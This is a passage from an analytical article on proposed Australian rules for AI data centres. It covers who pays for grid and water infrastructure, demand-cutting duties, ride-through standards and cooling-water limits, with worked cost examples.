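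Western Sydney shows how large the upstream costs could be. Transgrid, which runs the high-voltage network in New South Wales, is in advanced talks to connect 8 GW of data centres there, about as much as the whole state's average demand. Bowen's request says growing demand from data centres means the state will need the Sydney Ring South transmission project three years earlier than planned, at an extra cost of A$1 billion in present-value terms. Building a project early adds to its cost, even if the state would have needed it eventually, because customers start paying sooner.

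If all customers in the state repaid that A$1 billion over 40 years at an assumed 6% return, they would pay about A$66 million a year. A household that uses 5 MWh a year would pay roughly A$4 to A$5 of that. This is a small amount for one project, but data centre demand may bring forward others, such as the transmission works for the New England renewable energy zone, which had an estimated capital cost of A$3.7 billion in 2024.

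### An upgrade whose customer never arrives

Suppose a network company delivers 10 TWh a year and recovers A$500 million from its customers, or A$50 per MWh. It then spends A$200 million on an upstream upgrade for the example facility. At a 6% return over 40 years, the upgrade adds A$13.3 million to the yearly cost. The table assumes that every customer pays the same charge per MWh and that a household uses 5 MWh a year.

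| What happens | Electricity carried | Network charge per MWh | Household pays per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre and no upgrade | 10.0 TWh | A$50.00 | A$250 |
| The facility opens and runs at 80% | 11.4 TWh | A$45.02 | A$225 |
| It uses only a quarter of that | 10.35 TWh | A$49.59 | A$248 |
| It never opens | 10.0 TWh | A$51.33 | A$257 |

If the facility never opens, the other customers pay the whole A$13.3 million every year, or A$532 million over the life of the upgrade, even though they had no say in the network company's or the developer's decision. The network company still gets its return, and the developer may have lost only its application costs.

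When the facility does open, households save A$25 a year because more volume spreads fixed costs, as Charlton argued. But large users usually pay much less per megawatt-hour than households do. If the facility paid A$10 instead of A$45, it would contribute about A$14 million a year, barely enough to cover its own upgrade, and the saving for households would almost vanish. Bowen accepts that data centres help spread existing costs but asks that they still pay the new costs they cause.

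A data centre is more likely than a smelter to leave a grid upgrade unused. According to the request, developers ask for very large capacity, offer little certainty about how much they will use, and can easily lodge several applications. AEMO found that developers had cancelled about 36% of the projects on its 2025 list, which supports this concern.

### Bowen's proposed network charges

The request identifies seven gaps in the National Electricity Rules.

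| Gap | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Data centres on local distribution networks need not negotiate payments for transmission upgrades | Charge them for the upgrades they make necessary, including cost overruns |
| Network companies can choose whether to demand financial security | Require prepayments or bank guarantees for large connections |
| A company can sometimes move the unrecovered cost of one customer's assets onto everyone, with the regulator's approval | Restrict these transfers |
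| Large users have no public register | List existing and proposed sites of 5 MW or more |
| A customer that funds a shared transmission upgrade may see later arrivals use it without paying | Refund part of the cost as others connect |
| Customers connected directly to the transmission network do not pay for state energy schemes | Let states charge them, partly according to requested capacity |
| Transmission companies negotiate connection prices with little guidance | Publish guidance, possibly with a standard price per megawatt or kilometre |

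The financial security would do the most to prevent the loss in the A$200 million example. If the developer had to provide a bank guarantee for the full amount, the network company could claim on it when the project failed, and the household would still pay A$250. The request favours guarantees and prepayments because a network company can use them without going to court. It also calls for companies to take legal action where necessary instead of charging other customers. Upgrades often cost more than forecast, so a guarantee based only on the first estimate would leave some of the risk with households.

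Security would also discourage speculative applications. The request cites Ohio, where stronger requirements halved the connection queue. This is encouraging, but the drop alone does not show whether the developers who left were speculators or smaller companies with real projects and less cash.

The public register would help AEMO and network companies spot duplicate and dormant applications, but Mallesons' *Who pays for the grid?* points out that the register would not include a data centre's customers or potential customers. If four developers each applied for 200 MW in the hope of winning the same AI company's business, the register would show four separate projects. Planners would need the customer's name, at least in confidence, to see that only one was likely to go ahead.

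The proposals look weaker for sites connected directly to the transmission network, as very large campuses often are. Mallesons notes that funding a shared upgrade would apparently remain voluntary for these sites, so the protection for households would depend on the new pricing guidance. That could give developers a reason to connect to the transmission network to avoid the stricter rule for distribution networks.

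It will also be hard to decide which data centre caused which cost. No single site is responsible for the earlier start of Sydney Ring South. Splitting the extra A$1 billion equally across 8 GW gives A$125,000 per megawatt, or A$25 million for the example facility. If only half of the 8 GW is built, the cost per megawatt doubles. The rules would then have to either charge those sites more or leave households to pay the difference.

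The AEMC received the second part of the request on 22 July and listed it as pending in early August. Its standard process takes 6 to 12 months. Bowen did not say what should happen to data centres that have already applied for connections. Mallesons expects the government to prefer broad coverage that includes them, and suggests that network companies may start applying some of the changes under existing rules.

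### The New South Wales plan

New South Wales has gone further than the federal proposals by suggesting prices. Its energy minister, Penny Sharpe, said data centres could account for 11% of the state's energy use by 2030 and must cover the cost of network connections (New England Times, 2026).

The state government introduced the Electricity Infrastructure Investment Amendment Bill on 5 August. According to Mallesons, it would let the energy minister declare "access schemes" to control which large users can connect to particular parts of the network. The bill defines a large user as one with a connection of at least 5 MW, and regulations would add further conditions. When introducing the bill, the minister indicated that the target was data centres, not hospitals or train networks.

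The body that sets the fees would have to consider the principle that large users, not other customers, pay for the infrastructure they need. The bill forbids it to consider maximising the financial value for other customers. Fees would therefore probably be limited to recovering costs, which would protect households from new costs but give them no share of what a developer might be willing to pay for scarce capacity.

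A consultation paper published on 17 August proposed charges for sites of 15 MW or more, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth. Developers would provide an entry bond of A$30,000 per megawatt when they applied for a connection, or A$6 million for a 200 MW facility. They would also pay a network upgrade fee of A$200,000 per megawatt in the Sydney, Newcastle and Wollongong region, or A$40 million for the same facility. The fee would be half as much elsewhere, which would give developers a reason to avoid the most congested part of the grid.

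These charges are low compared with the cost of an AI data centre. The Beetaloo proposal would cost about A$20 million per megawatt, so the upgrade fee is roughly 1% of that. The fee also might not cover the cost of upgrades. Data centres would have to pay it on 5 GW of capacity to cover just the extra cost of bringing Sydney Ring South forward. In the A$200 million example, a fee of A$40 million would pay for a fifth of the upgrade.

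Another New South Wales proposal gives households more protection because it would make a data centre guarantee payment for the capacity reserved for it, used or not. The half-empty site in the example would then pay for its full share of the upgrade. A guarantee from a company with no assets would be worth little, so the state would still need a bank or a financially strong parent company to back the guarantee.

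On 1 September, Reid and colleagues still described the legislation as a bill. The state planned to develop the access scheme in 2027 and might use competitive bidding to allocate scarce capacity. The consultation paper also says the state could end its own requirements if national reforms make them unnecessary.

### Who is switched off first

The July media release promised to legally require data centres to cut their power use when the grid needs it, but did not specify by how much, for how long or how often. On 29 October, Hannam reported that Bowen had proposed changes to electricity market rules that could force data centres to shut down to help stabilise the grid if they lack enough firm power.

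The AEMC's July advice is one possible model for such a rule. According to Mallesons, a data centre that did not meet the proposed firm-contract duty could be fined and also disconnected early during load shedding. Load shedding is a last resort, in which AEMO orders network companies to cut off some customers because supply can't meet demand. A data centre would therefore lose power early only if it had too few firm contracts, and only during a serious shortage. A site with enough firm contracts would keep its usual place in the disconnection order.

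Bowen's October proposal may differ from that design, and it does not yet bind any data centre. The final rule would need to specify how quickly a site could regain its ordinary place in the order of power cuts after signing more contracts, and whether sites that serve hospitals or emergency services are exempt. Exempting a whole building could be too broad, since one hospital's records might occupy only a few racks in a 200 MW site. States also decide which customers lose power last, so a national order for data centres would have to fit with their priorities.

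Disconnecting data centres when supply is short would protect households from some blackouts, but the threat of it might not persuade many operators to buy firm power. The NEM's reliability standard allows for a shortfall of 0.002% of annual demand, equivalent to about ten minutes of average use a year. Large data centres also have backup generators, and an operator might accept a small risk of running them for a few hours if firm contracts cost much more. Fines would probably influence operators more than disconnections would.

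Early disconnection also comes too late to prevent high prices. Before AEMO orders load shedding, the wholesale price has usually risen towards its legal maximum of more than A$20,000 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that reduced its demand earlier could help avoid the high price and the blackout. Registering data centres, as the AEMC recommends, would let AEMO direct them to make such reductions. In *Operational integration and visibility of large inverter-based loads* (2026), AEMO separately asks for rule changes to help it see and manage large users of this kind.

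The more specific New South Wales proposal would make network companies require, in their connection agreements, that a data centre cut its grid demand by 25% for up to two hours when the grid is under stress. If the example facility were drawing 160 MW, it would have to cut 40 MW, saving up to 80 MWh. If all 8 GW of the data centres in talks with Transgrid opened and ran at 80% of capacity, the rule would free up 1,600 MW. That would be very useful in a short emergency, but an evening shortage can last longer than two hours.

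The AEMC prefers voluntary flexibility. It would let a data centre sign a "flexible demand" connection agreement, and it proposes a faster connection route for sites that connect behind a battery. This should attract operators who can reduce demand at low cost, but it can't guarantee a particular amount of reduction. The government would have to reject the AEMC's view, or add a rule like the one in New South Wales, to deliver the obligation it announced in July.

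### What generators, batteries and AI training can deliver

Diesel generators can reduce grid demand more than any other option at most existing sites, because operators install enough of them to run the building through a blackout. The example facility could supply all 160 MW itself while its fuel lasted. To cut 40 MW for two hours, it would burn about 22,000 litres, assuming 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour. At A$1.80 a litre, the fuel would cost nearly A$500 per megawatt-hour, far above the usual price of grid power but well below the market's maximum price.

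Diesel backup generators pollute the air, which is a serious drawback if dozens of sites in western Sydney start them on the same hot evening. Planning conditions may limit the hours the generators can run. An operator would also want to keep enough fuel for a blackout, which is most likely when the grid is already short of power.

The batteries inside a data centre usually keep the servers running for only a few minutes while the generators start, so they can't cover a two-hour reduction. A separate 40 MW battery with 80 MWh of usable storage could do so without interrupting any computing, provided it was full at the start. On other days, its owner could earn money by charging it when power is cheap and selling when power is expensive, but would need to keep some charge in reserve, or the battery might be empty when supply is short.

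Data centre operators can cut demand without an extra power plant by postponing AI training. They can save a copy of the partly trained model, pause or slow the computation, and continue later. In a 2025 field trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI and its partners cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping more urgent work running. This shows that a reduction like the one New South Wales proposes is technically possible. But the trial was very small compared with a 200 MW site, where thousands of chips may have to work together on a single model.

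The main obstacle to cutting demand is the cost of idle chips. Suppose a chip and its share of the cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, and the chip rents for A$3 an hour. Cutting one megawatt for an hour would idle 667 chips and lose about A$2,000 in rent. An operator would do this voluntarily when the wholesale price approached A$20,000 per megawatt-hour, but not on an ordinary evening when it reached A$300. Using diesel generators or a battery would usually be cheaper than idling chips.

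Data centres that mostly answer users' requests can postpone less of their work, though a company may be able to send some requests to another city. Requiring every data centre to pause the same share of its computing would therefore be much harder on some than on others. A rule that set a reduction in megawatts and let operators choose how to meet it would avoid this problem, as long as it also limited diesel use.

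### How 60 data centres dropped off the grid in Virginia

In July 2024, 60 data centres in the US state of Virginia disconnected from the grid and switched to backup power at almost the same time, removing 1,500 MW of demand.

iTnews' *AEMC draws up electricity rules for data centres in AI boom* quotes the AEMC's explanation. All the sites had a protection system that counted electrical faults and disconnected the building if too many occurred within a set time. The grid operator did not know about this feature. The data centres did not return automatically, so someone had to reconnect them manually.

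An AEMC (2026) media release attributes the incident to a single fault, while w.media's *Australia to update grid rules amid surging data centre demand* (2025) refers to multiple faults. Both can be right, because equipment often tries to reconnect a damaged power line automatically, and each failed attempt causes another dip in voltage. The release also says "cascading failures" followed. W.media describes a temporary jump in frequency and a sustained drop in demand, which is a serious disturbance but not a widespread blackout.

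A sudden loss of demand can be as dangerous as the loss of a power station. Generators produce more power than customers use, which pushes up the grid's frequency and can raise its voltage. Other equipment may then disconnect to protect itself, which can turn the surplus into a shortage. A 1,500 MW loss like Virginia's would be more disruptive in Australia because it equals about 7% of the NEM's average demand, while Virginia belongs to a much larger connected grid.

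Australia has had a similar problem with generators. In September 2016, storms damaged transmission lines in South Australia and caused repeated voltage dips. Several wind farms cut their output because their control systems allowed only a limited number of dips within a set time, and AEMO did not know about those settings. The link to Victoria then overloaded and disconnected, and the whole state lost power. Operators later changed the settings, which suggests a technical standard can fix this kind of fault fairly cheaply if regulators find it in time.

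### The AEMC's draft ride-through standards

The AEMC published a draft rule on 12 March 2026 that would require large data centres to stay connected during certain voltage and frequency disturbances, then return to their previous power use within a set time. The draft also covers how large loads detect and respond to grid instability. w.media's *Australia moves to tighten grid rules for data centres* reports that sites could meet some emergency duties by rapidly reducing demand instead of disconnecting in fixed blocks.

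The draft sorts large loads into tiers so that the requirements match the harm a site could do to the grid. For sites on distribution networks, where most Australian data centres connect, it would raise the threshold for a "large" load from 5 MW to 30 MW. The 200 MW example facility would be well above that threshold. The reported minimum size for the national standards is also 30 MW, but that figure comes from a separate process.

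The 60 sites in the Virginia incident dropped an average of 25 MW each, which raises a doubt about the 30 MW threshold. If Australia had 60 sites of that size with the same protection settings, they could disconnect together even if none reached the threshold for the stricter standards. A lower threshold would impose testing costs on many small sites that pose little risk alone. The AEMC could instead require smaller sites to report their protection settings, so that AEMO could find shared weaknesses before they caused a blackout.

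Renew Economy reports that the draft would not apply retrospectively. Existing sites could therefore keep their current settings, at least until an operator needed a new or changed connection agreement.

The cost for new sites should be manageable. The AEMC says its standards largely match those used or proposed in Texas, Ireland and Finland, so operators could use the same equipment in Australia. But Reid and colleagues warn that requiring sites to stay on the grid instead of switching to backup power could affect operators' service guarantees to customers. A battery between the grid and the servers could help by keeping the servers running while the site continued to draw power from the grid.

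The AEMC first planned to make a final rule in mid-2026. It postponed the decision to 29 October because the responses were complex, according to the AEMC (2026) project page. In July a technical working group was still refining the tiers, the voltage limits a site must withstand and the time it has to recover. It is unclear whether the commission met the October date, so the 30 MW threshold is best treated as provisional.

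### Whether household power prices would still rise

In July the energy ministers supported standards under which "consumers face no price impacts from data centres entering the grids". The network proposals could achieve most of this goal for network charges if they included full financial security, covered transmission-connected sites and applied to projects already in the queue. Ride-through standards would help prevent blackouts and avoid the cost of emergency equipment. Without these standards, according to AEMC's *Access Standards Package 2* (2026), customers in general bear costs that the companies responsible should pay.

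Wholesale prices are harder to control because one extra customer can raise the price for everyone. Suppose other customers in a region are using 8,000 MW at A$120 per megawatt-hour. The example facility adds 160 MW, and AEMO has to accept an offer at A$130 to supply it. The data centre pays A$20,800 for that hour, and the other customers together pay an extra A$80,000. If this happened for four hours every evening, they would pay about A$117 million more a year, though long-term contracts would delay the effect on household bills. A one-off network fee of A$40 million does not address this cost.

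Cutting demand by 25% during emergencies would not prevent the price increase in the example either, because the increase happens on ordinary evenings, when no emergency rule applies. Even if the facility did cut 40 MW on those evenings, AEMO might still need the more expensive offer to supply the remaining 120 MW.

The promise on prices therefore depends on both new generation and firming. The firm-contract duty is meant to stop new demand from upsetting the balance of supply and pushing up wholesale prices, according to AEMC's *Data centres bring clean firm energy be flexible and pay their way* (2026). A solar farm alone could lower prices at midday and leave them higher in the evening, when many households use the most power. Even a good mix of plants would not help until it was running, which is why critics put such a high price on the "build first" approach that Williamson reported.

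Higher wholesale prices could add more to household bills than the network costs in the Sydney Ring South example. Baringa modelled a 26% rise in New South Wales wholesale prices for 2035, which would add about A$170 a year to a A$2,000 household bill if wholesale power makes up a third of the bill. Bringing Sydney Ring South forward would add A$4 to A$5. Baringa's figure covers the whole data centre fleet and assumes no matching supply, so the real increase could be much smaller. Still, it suggests that a government focused on grid connection costs could miss most of the problem.

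Some costs would reach households even if the rules worked perfectly. Data centres would pass on their higher costs to the banks, retailers and other businesses that rent their computers, and those businesses could raise their prices. Reid and colleagues describe the government's position as a choice about who should bear the costs, with data centres and their customers paying instead of all electricity users. That is fairer to households that use little computing.

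A law banning data centres from raising power prices would be almost impossible to enforce against one company. Fuel costs, weather and power station breakdowns all move the wholesale price, and nobody can observe what it would have been without a particular data centre. Parliament could instead require AEMO or the AEMC to publish a yearly estimate of how all large data centres together affect household bills. If the estimate showed an increase, ministers could require new sites to bring more firm supply before they connected.

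## How the water rules would work

Albanese gave less detail on water than on energy. Country News quotes the July speech, in which he promised to make operators use as little water as possible, "maximise their energy efficiency" and pay for extra water infrastructure.

PM&C's September consultation paper covers water under the heading "Use innovative, efficient and sustainable solutions to minimise water use", which repeats the wording of the voluntary Expectations. The federal government still does not appear to have proposed a numerical limit. Saving water usually uses more electricity, so without a limit a developer can't easily tell how to meet the water and energy duties together.

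### How cooling uses water

In evaporative cooling, pumps carry warm water from the computer halls to a cooling tower, where part of it evaporates and takes the heat away. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so a tower evaporates about 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. The tower also needs some extra water because evaporation leaves minerals behind. According to *Cooling the cloud*, an article by the law firm Bird & Bird, scale builds up each time the water circulates, and the operator eventually has to replace the water.

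Air cooling, also called dry cooling, uses fans to blow outside air over coils like a car radiator's. It needs almost no water but more electricity than evaporative cooling. A dry cooler can't bring the liquid in its coils below the temperature of the outside air, while evaporation can cool water to the low or middle twenties on a 40-degree day if the air is dry. On such a day, many air-cooled sites would have to run refrigeration equipment as well, using extra electricity when households are running their air conditioners and the grid has little spare capacity.

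A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes, sometimes right up to the chips. The term can mislead because the heat still has to leave the loop, and if a cooling tower removes it, the tower evaporates water as usual. The site needs almost no new water if it uses a dry cooler instead.

Hybrid cooling systems run without water for most of the year and use it only in hot weather. Data Centre Review's *How to avoid drowning in data at the expense of freshwater supplies* (2026) compares designs for a 5 MW data centre in London. Cooling towers would use about 38 million litres a year, adiabatic coolers (which wet the incoming air when it is too warm) about 0.8 million, and dry coolers none. An adiabatic system would use more water in western Sydney than in London, because Sydney has many more hot days.

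### Water usage effectiveness and the example facility

The industry's usual measure is water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour of electricity its computing equipment uses. A lower number is better. At a WUE of 1, and treating all of its electricity as computing load, the example facility would use:

1,401,600,000 kWh × 1 litre = about 1.4 billion litres a year

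Water use per kilowatt-hour varies widely between real sites. Amazon reported an average of 0.15 litres for its cloud data centres worldwide in 2024. *Data Centres as Enabling Infrastructure* (2025), an industry-backed report by AirTrunk, estimates that Australian data centres use 5.5 billion litres of drinking water and 3.9 TWh of electricity a year, or 1.41 litres per kilowatt-hour. This is close to what cooling by evaporation alone would need, which suggests that much of Australia's existing data centre capacity uses evaporative cooling.

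| Litres per kWh | Water per year | Average day | Equivalent homes | Share of Sydney's or Melbourne's supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (Amazon's average) | 0.21 billion litres | 0.6 million litres | 1,100 | 0.04% |
| 1.0 | 1.40 billion litres | 3.8 million litres | 7,200 | 0.3% |
| 1.41 (Australian average) | 1.98 billion litres | 5.4 million litres | 10,200 | 0.4% |

The household column assumes about 530 litres per home per day. This follows from a water utilities' report, quoted in techpartner.news' *Calls for efficiency standards for water use in data centres*, which equates 40 million litres a day with the use of 70,000 to 80,000 households. The last column assumes each city uses about 500 billion litres a year, roughly what the published percentages for both cities imply.

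The first two rows overstate the total, because cooling and other equipment use some of the site's electricity. If computing accounts for 1.08 TWh of the 1.4 TWh, a WUE of 1 gives 1.08 billion litres. The last row needs no correction, because the Australian average is water divided by all the electricity the sites use.

One large data centre is therefore a small part of a big city's demand, but it could be a large load on a single suburb's pipes or a country town's supply. WUE can't distinguish between these cases. As Pursuit's *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply* points out, the ratio doesn't show whether a site uses drinking water or recycled water, or whether the local catchment can spare it. It also doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do. If an operator installed new chips that did the same work with half the electricity, the site could use half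 the water and still report the same WUE.

### What saving water costs in electricity

New South Wales has set numerical limits in the NSW Government's *NSW Data Centre Guidelines* (2026), which planners use to assess applications. They combine WUE with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.25 means that cooling and other equipment add 25% to the computers' own use. A developer can choose either of two designs:

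| Design | Maximum PUE | Maximum WUE |
|---|---|---|
| Uses more water and less electricity | 1.25 | 1.0 with drinking water, or 1.6 with non-drinking water |
| Uses less water and more electricity | 1.3 | 0.44 |

Suppose the example facility meets the first set of limits exactly and uses drinking water. Each year it uses 1.4 TWh of electricity, including 1.12 TWh for its computers, and 1.12 billion litres of water. Switching to the second design would cut annual water use by 628 million litres (56%) and raise annual electricity use by 56,064 MWh (4%). If the operator has to match all its electricity use with new supply, it would need about 26 MW of extra solar panels.

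That is about 89 kilowatt-hours for every thousand litres saved. A seawater desalination plant needs roughly 4 kilowatt-hours to produce as much drinking water. On these figures, letting the data centre evaporate water and replacing it with desalinated seawater would use far less electricity, provided the operator paid for the plant and pipes. But the limits are maximums, not measurements of a real building, so a well-designed site might save the water with a much smaller increase in electricity. Liquid cooling should help, because some new AI chips can run on liquid at 40 to 45 degrees, which a dry cooler can often supply without refrigeration.

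Larger estimates of the trade-off between saving water and saving energy probably describe older sites. Baringa's *How water resilience will shape the future of data centers* estimates that cooling accounts for about 40% of a facility's energy use and that dry cooling could raise this to 50% to 55%. Data centres recently proposed in New South Wales have an average PUE of 1.3, so cooling and everything else besides computing make up only 23% of their energy use.

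Dry cooling can also move some water use to power stations, many of which have cooling towers. At an assumed 2 litres per kilowatt-hour for coal power, generating the extra 56,064 MWh would take 112 million litres, less than a fifth of what the data centre saved. Supplying the whole facility with coal power would take 2.8 billion litres, twice its on-site use at a WUE of 1. Wind and solar farms need almost no water, so a strict renewable energy duty would also save water. But the savings would be in the Hunter or Latrobe valleys, so they would not help a water utility in western Sydney.

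### Forecasts for Sydney and Melbourne

Data centres now use about 3.5 billion litres of water a year in Greater Sydney, less than 1% of the city's total, according to W.Media's *NSW data centre water debate turns on who pays for peak demand* (2026). The utility Sydney Water forecasts that they will use about 250 million litres a day within a decade, or 91 billion litres a year, according to AAP's *Data centres set to suck up more water than breweries*. Paul Higham, a manager at the utility, called data centres "rapidly becoming the largest new water demand in the city".

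Sydney Water told a state parliamentary inquiry that data centre demand could reach 250 million litres a day by 2035, or 15% to 20% of Sydney's supply, if the proposed sites go ahead with water-intensive cooling. Industry modelling puts data centres at only 1.9% of supply by 2030. Overnight Success' *Australia's data centre water debate needs to cool down*, an investor newsletter, attributes the gap to cooling, but the forecasts are also for different years. Sydney Water more recently said that data centres could add 20% to 25% to the city's total demand by 2035. This is about the same as its earlier forecast, because a 25% addition makes up 20% of the new total.

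Cooling can't explain the whole difference. In AEMO's middle forecast, data centres on the eastern grid use 33.7 TWh in the year to June 2036. If New South Wales keeps its 66% share, its sites would use about 22 TWh. To reach 91 billion litres, they would need more than 4 litres per kilowatt-hour, about twice what a site cooled entirely by cooling towers would use. Sydney Water is probably counting many projects that AEMO expects developers to drop. The industry's figure of about 10 billion litres in 2030 is much more plausible for the near term, since it works out to roughly 1 litre per kilowatt-hour on AEMO's middle forecast for that year.

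A water utility has some reason to plan for the higher number, since a treatment plant takes longer to build than a data centre. But building for speculative projects carries the same risk for other customers as it does in electricity networks. The NSW guidelines report general agreement that water and energy planners need to align their modelling, including how they treat phantom demand.

The Victorian Government reports that Greater Western Water, which serves Melbourne's western suburbs, is assessing 19 data centre applications for a combined 19.7 billion litres a year, roughly 4% of the city's supply. This total isn't comparable to a forecast, because the utility has not approved the applications and some projects won't go ahead. Over the past year, 13 of the 15 data centres already in the utility's area used a combined 33 million litres. The average application is for about 1 billion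 litres a year, about 400 times the average use at those 13 sites.

Engel-Mallon and colleagues report even larger requests for single sites, up to 40 million litres a day, or 16 Olympic swimming pools. That would supply ten of the example facilities at a WUE of 1, so the largest requests probably include a generous margin or allow for later expansion.

### Hot days and who pays for them

Pipes and treatment plants have to be big enough for the days of highest demand, which annual totals don't show. Suppose the example facility averages 3.8 million litres a day but needs twice as much in a heatwave, and that new capacity costs A$5 million for each million litres a day. The facility would pay A$19 million if charged for its average use and A$38 million if charged for its peak. If the utility built for the peak but charged for the average, other customers would have to cover the A$19 million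 difference.

Data Centres Australia, the industry body, argues for giving average use more weight. It told a state pricing review that peak figures describe rare combinations of extreme weather and cooling settings, and that operators can store water on site and fill their tanks at night. Tanks work well for a hot afternoon, but a five-day heatwave would be harder because the facility would need to store 19 million litres, nearly eight Olympic pools. A fair rule might charge for the highest daily volume the operator is contractually entitled to take, so an operator with large tanks could contract for a smaller volume and pay less.

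The industry body also objects to making the first data centre in an area pay for infrastructure that later ones will share. It wants the first to recover some of the cost from those that follow. Bowen has proposed a similar refund for electricity networks, and it seems just as reasonable for water. The first developer would still carry the risk that nobody else comes, but that is better than leaving it with households.

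### Recycled water

Many residents would mind the volume less if data centres didn't take it from the drinking supply. Under the NSW guidelines, sites with water-intensive cooling should either use recycled water for all their cooling or have an agreement with their utility to switch to a source that doesn't depend on rain. Until they switch, they may use drinking water, but they must offset it, for instance by paying for new supply or for water-saving programs elsewhere. They must also design the site to use less water in a drought. In Sydney, using recycled water also reduces the wastewater that flows to the ocean and can delay expensive upgrades to coastal treatment plants.

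Approved projects have been much less ambitious. RNZ (2025) found that only three of ten approved applications estimated how far they would cut their use of public water with sources such as rainwater, and the highest estimate was 15%. The estimate for a 320 MW AirTrunk site was 0.4%. The company has since said that it expects to use much less water than its early planning documents suggested, and that it is working with Sydney Water to run the site almost entirely on recycled water. This suggests that developers can cut their use of public water by far more than their applications state, but also that an application is poor evidence of how much water a site will use.

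The switch away from drinking water depends on pipes and treatment plants that don't exist yet in many places. Sydney Water's *Data centres* warns that sites may need drinking water as a temporary or backup supply. Even if a data centre rarely uses its backup, the utility must keep capacity available for it in the drinking-water network. The national standards would need a deadline for the switch, because otherwise a site could keep using its temporary supply for as long as it operates.

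### State rules that a national standard would join

New South Wales is reviewing what data centres should pay. Developers already pay the full cost of any pipeline upgrade that directly benefits their site, plus a contribution that varies by location, according to the NSW Government's *NSW Data Centre Consultation Paper* (2026). But data centres connect quickly and are likely to use spare capacity that the utility built for future homes. At 3.8 million litres a day, the example facility could take the capacity meant for 7,200 homes. The NSW Government's *NSW Data Centre Policy Framework* (2026) says current prices don't cover the full cost of serving data centres, which need more water and a more reliable supply than other customers.

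The state has asked its Independent Pricing and Regulatory Tribunal (IPART) to recommend a new framework. The aim, according to IPART's *Review of the water pricing framework for data centres*, is for operators to fund both upfront and ongoing costs without an undue burden on other customers. The review will start once the government finalises its terms. IPART received 65 submissions on the draft terms by 2 October, according to its *Draft Terms of Reference* (2026). Until new prices are in place, the guidelines suggest "take or pay" contracts, under which an operator pays for an agreed volume of water whether or not it uses it. In November a state parliamentary committee also urged developers to cover the costs of water services and upgrades, according to EconoTimes' *NSW Panel Urges Water-Cost Reform, Drops Two Moratorium Proposals* (2026).

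Victoria already requires large new users to pay the full cost of the water infrastructure for their projects. Its September plan adds water referral controls, which send planning applications to a water authority for assessment. Climate Control News reports that South Australia requires some applicants to include advice from SA Water, the state utility, that there is enough water for the proposed site. This check could miss the combined demand of several projects if SA Water compared each one separately with the same spare supply.

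A national standard would add the most in places without such rules. It could also help New South Wales, whose limits have some weaknesses. A developer can exceed them if its utility agrees, for example in return for saving water elsewhere. The drinking-water limit of 1.0 is fairly easy to meet, since nine of twelve recent proposals already had an average WUE of 1.0. And the limits apply to a design running at full computing load in average weather, so a site could comply and still use more water once it is operating.

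### Project Ares

The Barkly region of the Northern Territory has very different water problems from Sydney. A proposed data centre there, Project Ares, would draw up to four billion litres of groundwater a year. That is more than all of Greater Sydney's data centres use now, and about as much as 20,000 homes use. The territory's environment regulator has ordered the developer to prepare an environmental impact statement.

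Recycled water could replace very little of the four billion litres. Tennant Creek, the region's main town, has about 3,000 people. If each produced 200 litres of wastewater a day and the project collected all of it, that would supply about 5% of the total. Dry cooling would save far more water, but it would use a lot of extra electricity because the Barkly is one of the hotter parts of Australia.

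UNSW researcher Sonia Qadir told Climate Control News that federal law can't stop a developer from draining a community's water supply. The national standards could change this. They are politically easier to introduce for water than for energy because the territory's chief minister has accepted national rules on water.

### A cap, a ratio or a price

The bill could limit how much water a site takes, set an efficiency ratio such as water usage effectiveness (WUE), or make operators pay the full cost of their supply.

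| Rule | What it does well | Main weakness | Effect on Project Ares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on volume | Protects a particular river, aquifer or network | Needs good local data | Could shrink or stop the project if the aquifer can't spare the water |
| Efficiency ratio | Prevents wasteful designs | Total use still grows with each new site | A WUE limit of 1 would allow all four billion litres if the computers used 4 TWh |
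| Full-cost price | Protects other customers' bills | Operators may pay and keep using water | Little effect if the developer drills its own bores and groundwater is cheap |

Much of the water sector favours a ratio. The Australian Water Association wants governments to set and enforce targets for both WUE and PUE. Loveday (2025), in *Australian water sector sets out priorities for data centre water management*, reported that the utilities' association had asked governments to consider minimum standards for both. A ratio suits the approval stage because an operator can't easily replace a cooling system later. Smart Water Magazine's *Australia sets rules* estimates that the design locks in a site's water use for 20 to 30 years. But a single national WUE limit could be a mistake. A very low limit would waste electricity at a coastal site with plenty of recycled water, while a limit of 1 could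 be far too lenient in the Barkly.

Charging operators the full cost of water is fair, but the price would have to be very high to change how they cool their buildings. At an assumed A$3 per thousand litres, the example facility's 1.4 billion litres would cost A$4.2 million a year, compared with about A$140 million for electricity at A$100 per megawatt-hour. Moving to the lower-water design in the NSW guidelines would save A$1.9 million in water but add A$5.6 million in electricity. Water would have to cost about A$9 per thousand litres for the operator to break even. Pricing can therefore meet Albanese's promise that data centres will pay for extra infrastructure, but probably not his promise that they will minimise their water use.

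Only a cap limits total water use. It would work best if set locally, because a volume that is trivial for Melbourne could empty a small aquifer. Federal law could require each large data centre to hold a water allocation with an annual and a daily maximum, and let the state or its water authority set the amount after accounting for all other water use. For Project Ares, the limit would depend on how fast rain refills the aquifer and how much towns, cattle stations and Aboriginal communities already take. A cap could also fall automatically in a drought, which would push operators towards hybrid cooling.

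The strongest standard would probably combine a moderate WUE limit for new designs, local caps and full payment for infrastructure. It would also need published water meter readings. EconoTimes' *Unsustainable* (2026) notes that the data needed to answer questions about data centres' energy and water use are not available. New South Wales asks developers for their average and maximum water demand but lets them supply these figures confidentially. The state parliamentary committee wants a public register of each site's power and water needs. If the federal register also recorded actual use by day and by source, residents could check whether a site that promised to use recycled water was still using the drinking supply.

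## What the standards could do to planned investment

The standards can only reduce investment that would otherwise have gone ahead, and developers will probably never build most of what they have announced. Ikonomou's *Anthony Albanese’s AI data centre plan faces calls for pause* reports that one of Australia's largest banks puts the data centre pipeline at more than A$155 billion. Forecasts of spending are much lower. *Built to scale*, a report by Allens, a law firm that advises data centre investors, uses Morgan Stanley figures to project A$32 billion to A$42 billion over five years. 张's *居民抗议卡住供电，“澳洲版CoreWeave”暴跌45%！AI基建交付担忧蔓延*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Goldman Sachs expects A$50 billion to A$65 billion for Australia and New Zealand together.

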